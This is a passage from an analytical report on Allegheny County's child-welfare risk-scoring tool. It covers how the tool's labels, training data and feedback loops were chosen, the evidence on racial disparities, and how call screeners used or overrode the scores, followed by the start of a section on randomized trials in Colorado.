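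The model estimates each child's probability of removal and converts it to a rank. Each point on the scale covers 5 percent of the child records that the developers used, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. As a result, the high-risk default initially covered 24 percent of referrals, although only 15 percent of child records score 18 or above. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of having at least one in the top 15 percent. The actual chance is lower because siblings share parents and household records, but larger families are still more likely to have a child who scores that high.

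The defaults have changed too. Version 1 had a "mandatory screen-in", which supervisors could override. Its developers chose the threshold to capture as many deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment as possible, and it would have flagged 60 of 123 such cases. Version 2 added the default for closing low-risk referrals. At first it applied only to scores of 10 or less where every child was at least 12, which covered 4 percent of referrals. The county widened the default to its present limits in October 2019.

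### Two labels, then one

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted removal within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted another referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives several reasons for dropping the second model. Repeated calls can come from a custody dispute in which nobody is harming the child. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts referral tends to overrepresent Black children. Screeners found that many calls with high re-referral scores did not seem to need an investigation. A comparison with hospital records also suggested that these scores added nothing to the removal scores.

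These are good reasons, but the change made the label depend more on the agency. Another referral usually comes from someone outside the agency, such as a teacher, a relative or a doctor. A removal normally requires an investigator to visit, a caseworker to ask for it and a judge to agree. The county argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. These safeguards protect families against some weak cases, but a judge rules only on cases that the agency brings.

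Other labels had worse problems than removal, which was the most serious outcome common enough to predict. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. The developers also rejected substantiation, an investigator's formal finding that an allegation is true, because its definition was not very meaningful for neglect referrals.

### How the score reaches the county's records

The score affects whether an investigator visits, and the visit affects whether the county learns anything that could lead to a removal. Under Version 1, staff investigated 61 percent of referrals marked as mandatory and 31 percent of those marked low. The defaults in Version 2 strengthened this link. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the period before the tool with the year from late October 2019, adjusting for differences in the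 families. The chance of being screened in rose from 55.8 to 77.2 percent for children in the high-risk group and fell from 33.0 to 25.5 percent for those in the low-risk group.

Keeping the score from investigators prevents one kind of feedback. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might interpret an untidy kitchen differently, and a removal influenced by the score could then be counted as confirming it. However, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, in 2018 the county gave the score to its field screeners, who visit some homes before the screening decision. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also describe a "one caseworker" model, in which workers who screened in a referral kept it for investigation. If that model applied to field screeners, some investigators had seen the score.

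The inputs also create a shorter feedback loop, which doesn't depend on retraining the model. Version 1 counted a child's past referrals with validated findings and any time in foster care over the previous 548 days. Suppose two families have the same troubles, but one scores 18 and the other 17. The first is more likely to be investigated, and if the investigator confirms a problem, that finding becomes an input the next time someone calls about the family. If the second family isn't investigated, its file contains only the call. Whether the finding raises the first family's next score depends on the other variables, because many of them overlap.

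Allegheny County DHS says the algorithm loses access to a report once the law requires the county to delete it from the case system. For unfounded reports, this can happen after a year and 120 days. But since 2015 the county has kept some information that the state deletes, partly for future risk assessments, so the algorithm may now have access to some history for longer.

The county also required a worker to make a field visit if a family had a fourth referral within two years without an investigation. These visits produced information about families whom screeners had repeatedly passed over. The county ended the rule in October 2019, when it also widened the low-risk default.

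### Why the training sample matters

Suppose 1,000 referrals look identical in the county's data, and 20 percent would end in removal if someone investigated. Screeners choose at random which to investigate and close the rest, and no child in a closed referral is removed. An analyst can count the closed referrals as cases without a removal, or leave them out.

| Referrals investigated | Removals | Rate if closed referrals count as negatives | Rate among investigated referrals |
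|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 140 | 14% | 20% |
| 900 | 180 | 18% | 20% |

The families are the same in both rows. With the first method, a higher screening rate makes them look more dangerous, so a high score that leads to more investigations produces data that appear to justify the score. The amplification factor can exceed 1 in this kind of loop. The second method avoids this problem as long as screeners do not pick cases using information that the model lacks.

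In practice screeners do use such information, and a default that screens in more cases brings in some that a screener would previously have closed for good reasons. The raw counts published by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince show how much the choice of method would matter. The table covers children whom Version 3 of the model places in the high-risk group. Scores for children referred before the tool existed were calculated retrospectively.

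| High-risk group | Before the tool (2015–16) | After (2019–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 51% | 82% |
| Removed within 180 days, among those screened in | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| The same removals, counting everyone screened out as a negative | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Removed within 180 days, whether screened in or out | 9.7% | 8.2% |

An analyst using only investigated cases would conclude that high scorers' risk of removal had fallen by about a quarter, while one who counted closed cases as negatives would conclude that it had risen by about a fifth. In the last row, which includes removals after a later referral, the risk appears to fall by about a sixth. Screening does not explain all of that fall, because the pandemic began halfway through the later period and removals also fell after abuse referrals, which the county always investigates.

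Allegheny chose the safer method and trained its removal model on investigated cases. Any selection error would then tend to run in the opposite direction, as in the bail example.

However, more consistent screening makes the data less informative for later models. Before the tool, screeners investigated so many low-risk families and closed so many high-risk cases that the county had outcomes for almost every kind of case. After the tool was introduced, the share of low-risk families they investigated fell from 31 to 19 percent in the raw counts. The county now has fewer chances to find out whether low scores are too low for some kinds of family.

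Abuse referrals offer a partial remedy. The county scores them but investigates all of them, so their outcomes do not depend on who received a high score. An analyst could use them to check whether a score of 15 means the same risk in each version. But abuse referrals involve different allegations, so a consistent result would not prove that the score works for neglect.

### Which records each version used

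| Version | Date | Referrals used for training | Could it include outcomes from after deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | April 2010 to April 2014 | No |
| Trial rebuild, not adopted | January 2017 | April 2010 to July 2014 | No |
| 2 | November 2018 | April 2010 to July 2014 | No |
| 3 | July 2019 | Not established | Yes |

The developers of Version 2 started with 82,211 records, each covering one child in one referral, and kept the 45,801 from referrals the county had investigated. They followed outcomes until 31 July 2016, the day before the tool went live, so the labels could not include a judge's decision prompted by a high score. Although Version 2 was a new model in many respects, it was trained on the decisions of screeners who had never seen a score.

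The two-year label helps explain this. A family referred on the day the tool went live did not have a complete outcome until August 2018, only four months before Version 2 replaced Version 1. By July 2019, nearly a year of referrals made while the tool was in use had complete outcomes.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the county re-estimated the model and applied new weights in July 2019, but their timeline doesn't include the training period. If the developers reused the old sample, the label loop remained open. If they used the newest complete cases, the loop closed, and its effect would depend on how many records came from after August 2016. A sample ending in mid-2016 would be mixed, because screeners would have made the first decision without a score but might have had one for later calls about the same family.

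To avoid feedback, the county had to rely on old data, so in 2018 it was scoring families with a model trained on referrals four to eight years old. In the meantime, Pennsylvania had widened its definition of child abuse and required more kinds of professionals to report it. The county also lost useful variables because treatment categories and benefits data no longer matched those in the training sample. The trial rebuild in January 2017 was somewhat reassuring because the new weights predicted no better than the existing ones, but it added only three months of referrals.

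The county also corrected its accuracy figure for Version 1. It had reported that, about 77 percent of the time, the model would score a child who was later removed from home higher than a child who was not. But the test had mistakenly put siblings in both the training data and the test data, so the model was partly predicting outcomes for families it had been trained on. The county revised the figure to 70 percent. Version 2, which kept all the children on a referral together when the data was split, reached 76 percent. It was slightly more accurate for non-Black children (77 percent) than for Black children (74 percent).

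### The 2019 impact evaluation

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University published the first independent evaluation of the tool's impact in 2019. They compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the tool with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018.

The tool changed which children the county investigated but did not increase the share investigated. More of the children screened in needed further action, meaning that the county opened a case or received another referral within 60 days. The racial gap in case openings narrowed, mainly because investigators opened cases for more white children. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, though only 11 screeners had handled enough calls in both periods for the comparison.

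Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports a possible slight fall in accuracy for children whom the county screened out, mostly those aged four to six. More of the screened-out children were the subject of another call within 60 days. The tool may not be the cause, because the county changed its rule on field visits when the tool went live. It stopped requiring a visit for every referral involving a child under seven and began requiring one only for children under four, so those aged four to six lost that protection.

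The people who open cases do not normally see the score, which makes case openings a fairer test. But case openings measure what the agency decided a family needed, and the evaluation could not compare that with what happened to children whom nobody visited.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the most detailed study of the tool's effects. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data consulting company.

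The study covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. For screening, it compares the gap between Black and White children before and after August 2016. This design assumes that the gap would have continued its earlier trend without the tool. For removals, the study also uses a second design, with abuse referrals as a control group. If the removal gap narrowed for neglect but not for abuse, a general change in the county's treatment of Black families would be a less likely explanation.

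| Outcome | Gap before (percentage points) | Change after |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all neglect referrals | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removed within three months, first design | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Removed within three months, with abuse referrals as control | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The evidence that the screening gap narrowed is most convincing for high scores, where the default applies and the narrowing lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this narrowing largely to the default, which left screeners less room for their own judgment. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly rebounded.

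The removal result is less certain. The 1.7-point fall is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no change. The first design gives a more precise estimate but cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other efforts to reduce disparities at the time.

The raw counts in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later evaluation show a screening gap of 13.5 percentage points in 2019–20, twice the 6.7 points recorded before the tool. When they adjusted for risk category, age, case history and other factors, they found that the gap had instead narrowed, from 5.0 to 3.4 points. By then, the county had begun to investigate most new referrals about families with open cases, which Rittenhouse and colleagues exclude. But adjusting for risk category also removes any part of the gap that comes from Black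 children having higher scores. The adjusted figures therefore show whether staff treated children with similar scores alike, but not whether the scores themselves were fair.

### Errors judged by later removals

A narrower gap would not be an improvement if the county had achieved it by overlooking children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for two kinds of error. They counted a referral as a false negative if the county screened it out but a child was removed within six months. They counted it as a false positive if the county investigated but did not remove a child in that time. A second version instead defined false positives as investigations that did not substantiate any allegation.

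| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positives, by removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positives, by substantiation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All the rates fell for both groups. With the tool, high-scoring referrals had fewer false negatives but more investigations that did not lead to a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because leaving a child in serious danger is probably worse than an unnecessary investigation, and a visit may bring help that prevents a removal.

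Judging errors by removals can misclassify decisions. If the county closes a referral and the child is then harmed, but nobody calls again, the decision counts as correct. If an investigator finds a family in trouble and arranges help that keeps the child safely at home, the decision to investigate counts as an error. A mistaken removal counts as a success. The researchers acknowledge that removal decisions can be wrong, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they are wrong.

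Fewer removals would also reduce false negatives, even if screening did not improve. As a check on general trends, Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives rose among abuse referrals. Because the county investigates every abuse referral, this increase means only that removals within six months became rarer. They fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for White children and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black children. A similar trend among neglect referrals could account for much of the fall in false negatives. But that trend may not have occurred, because the study's three-month figures for abuse referrals since 2015 show no clear decline.

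The large fall in the substantiation row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool's developers, including two of the study's three authors, had rejected substantiation as a label for neglect referrals.

### Contact with the system as evidence of risk

Critics of the tool object that its data reflect more than harm to children. In *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019), Emily Keddell, a social work researcher in New Zealand, argues that child protection records also reflect whom agencies watch, whom people report and how officials decide. Poor and minority families have more contact with public agencies for reasons other than maltreatment. If a model counts such contact as a sign of danger, closer surveillance can raise a family's predicted risk.

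In a 2023 audit, *The Devil Is in the Details*, Marissa Gerchick, Tobi Jegede, Tarak Shah and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that technical choices in Allegheny's tool amounted to policy decisions about families. They criticised the household score, under which one person's history can affect everyone, and the use of criminal justice and behavioral health records. They also objected to variables that record whether someone has ever been in a system, because a family can never clear such a record.

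The county's own documents support parts of this critique. The variables in Version 1 included whether the child or the alleged perpetrator had ever been on juvenile probation. The treatment records cover publicly funded services, so a parent who pays a private therapist may not appear in them. About 10 percent of referrals had no score in 2017 because the county knew too little about the family, and staff investigated only 23 percent of unscored referrals. By the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39 percent of white children.

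These figures don't prove that the scores are wrong. Poverty can increase both the risk of neglect and contact with agencies, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that the link between poverty and maltreatment is causal. The county also disputes that using services always raises a score. It reports that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families.

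The audit and the study of racial gaps are also compatible, because they make different comparisons. Gerchick and colleagues compared the tool with other ways of designing it, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to those made without it. A score can carry over old disparities and still lead to more even-handed decisions than screeners made before it. An evaluator needs an outcome from outside the agency to find out whether a high score means the same thing for Black and white children.

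### The check against hospital injuries

The developers found such an outcome at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. They linked the hospital's records to referrals and compared injuries with the scores the children would have received.

In the check on Version 1, 3.14 percent of children with a removal score of 20 had gone to the hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those who scored 1. For accidental falls, the rates were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. But this comparison used the highest score each child had ever received and included injuries from before the referral. Some of those injuries may have led to the referral, since doctors must report suspected abuse.

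For Version 2, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also looked at injuries after the referral. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of injury for children in the high-risk group with the odds for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 5 percent of other children were injured, a ratio of 1.46 would mean that about 7 percent of the high-risk group were injured.

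| Hospital visit after referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Children with high scores have more injuries treated at a hospital, which would not be expected if the score reflected only surveillance by caseworkers. The score therefore predicts more than the agency's own behaviour. This is the county's best answer to the claim that its model only predicts the agency's decisions.

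The check is weaker evidence that the score detects abuse specifically. The developers used cancer as a placebo because maltreatment does not cause it. Among non-Black children, however, the cancer ratio was 1.68, which is statistically significant and higher than the ratio for abuse. For this group, the figures do not support the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. In both groups, the score was also more closely related to injuries in general than to injuries from abuse. It may reflect poor health, hardship or how often families use this hospital, along with maltreatment.

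High scores were less closely linked to injuries for Black children on every measure. This would happen if agency contact had inflated some Black families' scores, but it could also happen if the comparison group of Black children had more injuries to begin with, or if families differed in where they sought care. The abuse category also depends on a doctor deciding whether an injury looks deliberate, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to suspect abuse when the child was Black.

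The injury data also cannot be used to tell whether an investigation would have protected the child. They come from before the tool went live, so they can be used to test the first two models but not to detect feedback after 2016. Repeating the check for each later version could detect it. If a group's scores rose from one version to the next but its injuries did not, the cause might be feedback, or it might be that the families were helped successfully. Separating the two requires comparing children who differ only in whether a screener saw the score, a comparison that researchers set up in Colorado.

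## Allegheny County's call screeners after the score arrived

Allegheny's call screeners and their supervisors could act on the score or override it, so its effect on the county's data depended on them. After August 2016 their decisions moved closer to the score, but they still used their own judgment. When a software fault displayed scores that were too low, they investigated many of the families anyway. Nobody has tested whether they became worse at judging calls without the score.

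### Work at the hotline

Before August 2016, a screener took the call, searched the county's records on the people involved and recommended what to do, and a supervisor made the final decision. The screener now runs the tool near the end of this process, after entering the referral and before recommending whether to close it, send someone for a preliminary visit or open an investigation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the paperwork. Staff had three hours of training before the tool went live.

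Screeners get little feedback on their decisions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a workflow with no step for telling them what an investigator found or whether a judge later removed a child. They do hear about some cases, for example when a caseworker complains about an unnecessary visit or when a new call about the same family leads them to look up what happened last time.

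Repeat calls are a poor way for screeners to learn whether they were right to close a referral. Suppose a screener closes 100 referrals, and in ten of them a child is in danger. If people call again about four of the ten, the screener can discover those four mistakes but not the other six. People may also call again about families where no child is in danger, so a repeat call does not prove that closing the referral was wrong. Investigations produce findings sooner, but the outcome the model predicts can take two years to appear, and by then the screener has handled hundreds of other calls.

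A screener who guesses the risk score finds out within minutes whether the guess was right. Practice can therefore make screeners better at predicting the score without making them better at recognising which children are in danger.

### Decisions moved towards the score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions from the 19 months before the tool with those from its first 17 months, leaving out referrals on which staff had no choice. The share screened in stayed at around 45 percent, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, but staff chose different cases. Among referrals with scores high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a sharp increase in the month the tool went live. The rate fell for referrals with low and moderate scores.

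Investigations also led to help somewhat more often. The county accepted 21 percent of investigated families for services, up from 18 percent, and connected another 23 percent to an existing case, up from 19 percent. This suggests the change in cases did not waste investigators' time, although the figures reflect what the agency decided to offer and don't measure how much danger the children were in.

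### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For more than two years, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the model might treat a family with three past referrals as having none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records in the county's system. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019.

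The county later recalculated the scores, which gave researchers an unplanned test for automation bias. Suppose some referrals correctly displayed a score of 13, while others displayed 13 but should have shown 18. If screeners followed only the number, they would investigate both kinds equally often.

| What the screener saw | Whether it was correct | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
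| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | Around 30% |
| Mandatory screen-in | All such referrals | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in | Displayed by mistake | 57% |

Staff overrode 34 percent of all mandatory screen-ins and 43 percent of the mistaken ones, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval. Investigators' decisions also supported the screeners. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

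These results are good evidence that screeners did not defer to low scores, but weaker evidence that they noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score would have done equally well on this test, because the family's records would have shown the history that the faulty calculation missed. The shift in decisions after August 2016 suggests that screeners did not ignore the tool altogether, so they probably treated the score as one piece of information among several.

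The tool may also have changed how screeners read the records. Referrals that should have displayed a mandatory screen-in message were about equally likely to be investigated whether or not the message appeared. In the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have begun to pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, the tool could influence the county's data even on calls where the screener saw the wrong score.

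The later version uses regressions to account for the season, the screener and the type of allegation. It also reports that a referral's other data partly predicted how wrong its score would be, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that screeners could see. That makes it harder to attribute the difference in screening to the displayed score.

The best hint of automation bias comes from 41 referrals that displayed a mandatory screen-in by mistake. Staff investigated them more often than comparable referrals without one, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. The sample is very small, and the increase in investigations was not statistically significant at the 1 percent level the researchers had chosen. Staff may also have accepted the default to avoid the extra work of an override, not because they believed the child was at high risk.

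### Screeners hired after the tool

Many of the screeners in the 2020 study had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would be as good at working around the score's errors. To find out, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven "senior" screeners had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived. Sixteen "junior" screeners had started after it arrived and handled at least 300. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

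The study covers 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Among similar referrals, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Over the full range of scores, from 1 to 20, the increase comes to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

At every score, junior screeners were also less likely than senior screeners to screen in a referral. The published estimates imply a gap of about 10 percentage points at a score of 1, but only 4 points at a score of 20. Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely mainly because they closed more low-scoring referrals. If that continues as senior screeners retire, the county will learn even less about whether its low scores are right.

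Senior and junior screeners compensated for the fault about equally well. For referrals without a mandatory screen-in, a score that was too low raised the chance of investigation by 14 percentage points among senior screeners and 15 among junior ones, compared with a correct score. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Screeners rarely corrected scores that were too high, whatever their experience.

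This is reassuring about staff who have only ever worked with a score, but they also had other sources of information. They took the calls, could read the same records as everyone else, and sat near experienced colleagues in an open office where staff discussed difficult cases. The study cannot show how well they would do if the senior screeners left or the county ended their access to the full records.

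Junior screeners' closer tracking of the score does not prove deskilling. They had less experience of any kind, and new staff may have relied more on a family's file even before there was a score. Senior screeners are also the ones who chose to stay in a job with high turnover. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and the data may not capture that complexity. Temporary screeners tracked the score about as closely as senior ones did, which does not fit the simple explanation that people who never worked without a score rely on it more.

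Following the score more closely could also be an improvement. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment, so they studied how decisions differed but not which were better. A fairer comparison would be between screeners whose first year came before the tool and screeners whose first year came after it. The county has calculated scores for referrals from before August 2016, so an analyst could compare how closely each group's decisions matched the scores. That comparison could show a loss of skill only if some of the later group also judged cases without seeing a score.

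### Racial gaps under the score alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. In April 2022, shortly before they were due to present the study at a conference, the county sent them better data and advised them to change which referrals they excluded. They reran the study in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

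| Share screened in | Black, original | White, original | Gap in points | Black, revised | White, revised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In both versions, the gap under the score alone is more than twice as large as the gap in staff's decisions. The county says the tool was designed to "augment the human decision", and its leaders say they never use it to automate decisions completely. The result is therefore not evidence that the tool caused harm as the county used it, but it does matter for proposals to strengthen the defaults or to save money by removing staff from the decision.

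The hypothetical policy would also investigate more families than staff did. Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 partly because it would produce about as many investigations as staff opened. That was nearly true in the original data, but in the revised data the policy would investigate 59 percent of Black and white children, while staff investigated 47 percent. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the overall rate fixed. They compare referrals involving at least one Black child with all other referrals. The gap between the two groups would have been 15 percentage points under the score alone, compared with 9 points under staff decisions both before and after the tool arrived. The 15-point gap is probably the better estimate of what automation would have done.

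In the original data, staff were more likely to investigate Black children than white children at both high and lower scores. They closed 31 percent of Black children's high-scoring referrals and 35 percent of white children's. Among children with lower scores, they investigated 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. The overall gap still narrowed because staff often closed high-scoring referrals and investigated lower-scoring ones, and more Black children had high scores. The smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that staff corrected a racial bias in the score.

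If staff had closed a third of high-scoring referrals and investigated two fifths of the others, regardless of race, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, but it fell only to 9. Within the high-scoring group, Black children may have had higher average scores than white children, which could explain some of the difference. This explanation fits Fogliato and colleagues' finding that staff did not follow the score more closely for one group than for the other.

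Staff gave Cheng and colleagues accounts consistent with this. Several thought the tool gave too much weight to contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. Some deliberately adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, but most described the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at the whole case.

In the original study, the score alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the figures are 48.4 and 50.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Their measure counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later removed from home or someone soon made another report, so it depended partly on the agency's own actions.

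### Two different baselines

Cheng and colleagues compare decisions by staff using the score with decisions based on the score alone, which bears on whether to keep people in the decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the racial gap in screening narrowed, compare staff using the score with staff who had none, which bears on whether to provide a score at all. A county could have good reason both to give staff a score and to keep them in the decision.

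The revised gap of 7.1 points is far below 17.9, but only 0.7 points below the gap of 7.8 before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate a larger reduction of 3.3 points, but neither estimate contradicts the finding about the score alone.

In a 2022 post for GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, a co-author of the racial gap study asked how an algorithm with more disparate recommendations could lead workers to make less disparate decisions. The default for high scores is one possible explanation. In the revised data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children had scores in the mandatory range. If the default raised the screen-in rate in that range by 20 percentage points for both groups, the overall gap would grow by 2.3 points. But screeners were already screening in a larger share of the high-scoring Black children. If the default raised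 the rate by 15 points for Black children and 30 points for white children, the overall gap would shrink by about 1.4 points.

### Guesses, calls and pressure to agree

In July 2021 researchers spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. According to Kawakami and colleagues, even after years of using the tool, most of them knew little about how it worked. This was partly deliberate, because the county worried that staff who understood the formula would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

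Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool produced its scores. Screeners researched a family and guessed the score, sometimes as a game, and their guesses were often close. They also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Staff correctly concluded, for example, that repeated referrals and younger children raised the score, but some of their other conclusions were wrong or too simple. They thought that adding people to a report always raised the score, but the number of children had a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the data, and experiences like this made some staff distrust the tool.

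The screeners gave more weight to details from the call. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, they investigated a family with a low score because the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the model had no information about that relative. Staff also considered whether a caller might have misunderstood another culture or be trying to get back at a former partner. The model includes broad categories of allegation but not this kind of detail.

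These examples help explain how screeners could compensate for wrong scores, but they do not show how often screeners judged a call correctly. Screeners also looked mainly for immediate dangers, such as a child left alone or a home without food, while the model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. A screener may therefore override a score because of this difference, without believing the score is wrong.

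Some staff followed the score against their own judgment. An analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings, and several people believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides but did not know what it was. One said that staff did not want to be "accused of not using the tool". Following the score for that reason differs from automation bias, as did the Kentucky judges' wish for protection from blame. Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The tool's designers had intended this to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious. When staff used the written explanation to question a score, they often got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right.

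Staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. They said they had become used to it and given up on improving it. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia, by contrast, appear to have relied on scores less over time. Judges have more independence than screeners, whose managers can review every override. But the Allegheny evidence consists of a small group's recollections. The county had also strengthened its defaults in the meantime, so a drop in override rates alone would not show that staff had lost confidence in their own judgment.

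### What the next model learns from an override

Suppose 100 referrals have the same records and a score of 19. In 60 of the calls, the screener hears nothing that changes their view of the risk, and 30 percent of these cases would end in a removal if the county investigated. In the other 40, the screener learns something reassuring that the model's data doesn't cover, such as that the parent with a criminal record never sees the child. Only 5 percent of these would end in a removal. The average for all 100 is 20 percent.

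| What staff do | Removals | Rate if analysts leave out closed referrals | Rate if they count them as having no removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate all 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Close the 40 reassuring ones | 18 | 30% | 18% |
| Close 40 at random | 12 | 20% | 12% |

Allegheny trained its removal model only on investigated referrals, so when staff correctly override the score and close a referral, the group looks more dangerous. The training data don't show that the 40 families whose referrals staff closed were relatively safe, and the model's estimate for the whole group rises from 20 to 30 percent. Staff then have to make the same correction for the next families with similar records.

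As long as they keep doing so, the estimate stays at 30 percent. If they stopped, perhaps because managers questioned their overrides, the county would investigate families like the 40 because of an estimate that was right only for families like the 60. Retraining on the outcomes of those investigations would bring the estimate back to 20 percent, but only after the county had investigated families whom a screener could have ruled out.

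Counting closed referrals as having no removal would preserve more of the staff's judgment, including their mistakes. In the last row of the table, staff have no useful information, but training still leads the model to underestimate the group's risk. It is not known whether overrides have affected Allegheny's model in either way, because the training sample for its July 2019 version is also unknown.

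*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explores training a model on experts' decisions where those decisions are consistent, to use what experts know without copying every individual error. The paper reports a test of this approach on child maltreatment hotline data. But consistency is weaker evidence of expertise once all the experts have seen the same score. If staff nearly always accept a mandatory screen-in because overriding it is difficult, their decisions will look consistent even when many of them disagree with it.

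The county could also record more of what screeners learn from a call. It did some of this in 2018, when it added categories of allegation to the model after staff asked for them. But screeners choose which allegations to enter. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when that might raise the score unfairly. When a screener corrects for the score in this way, the only trace in the record is a missing allegation.

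## Trials of child welfare scores in Colorado

Allegheny County gave its score to every screener at once, so researchers could only compare decisions before and after. Two Colorado counties instead chose at random which discussions included a score. In Larimer County, children whose cases came with a score later had fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment, though the evidence is only just strong enough to show a difference. In Douglas County, transcripts show that workers rarely changed a decision because of a score. Staff in both counties departed from simple models of a feedback loop, which assume that staff just investigate the cases with high scores.

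### The Larimer County trial

Most hotline reports in Larimer County go to a team of about five workers, who meet the next weekday morning and must agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30 percent of children. *Better Together?* describes a trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran there from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomized whether a team could see a risk score. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home. The model relied mostly on family history and did not use the current allegation.

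The sample consisted of 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 referrals. The researchers randomised whole households, and a household kept its assignment if someone called about it again. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time when it was available. Investigators did not normally see it.

A software error overwrote some of the random assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. Another 80 children began without a score and later received one, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

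### Hospital visits

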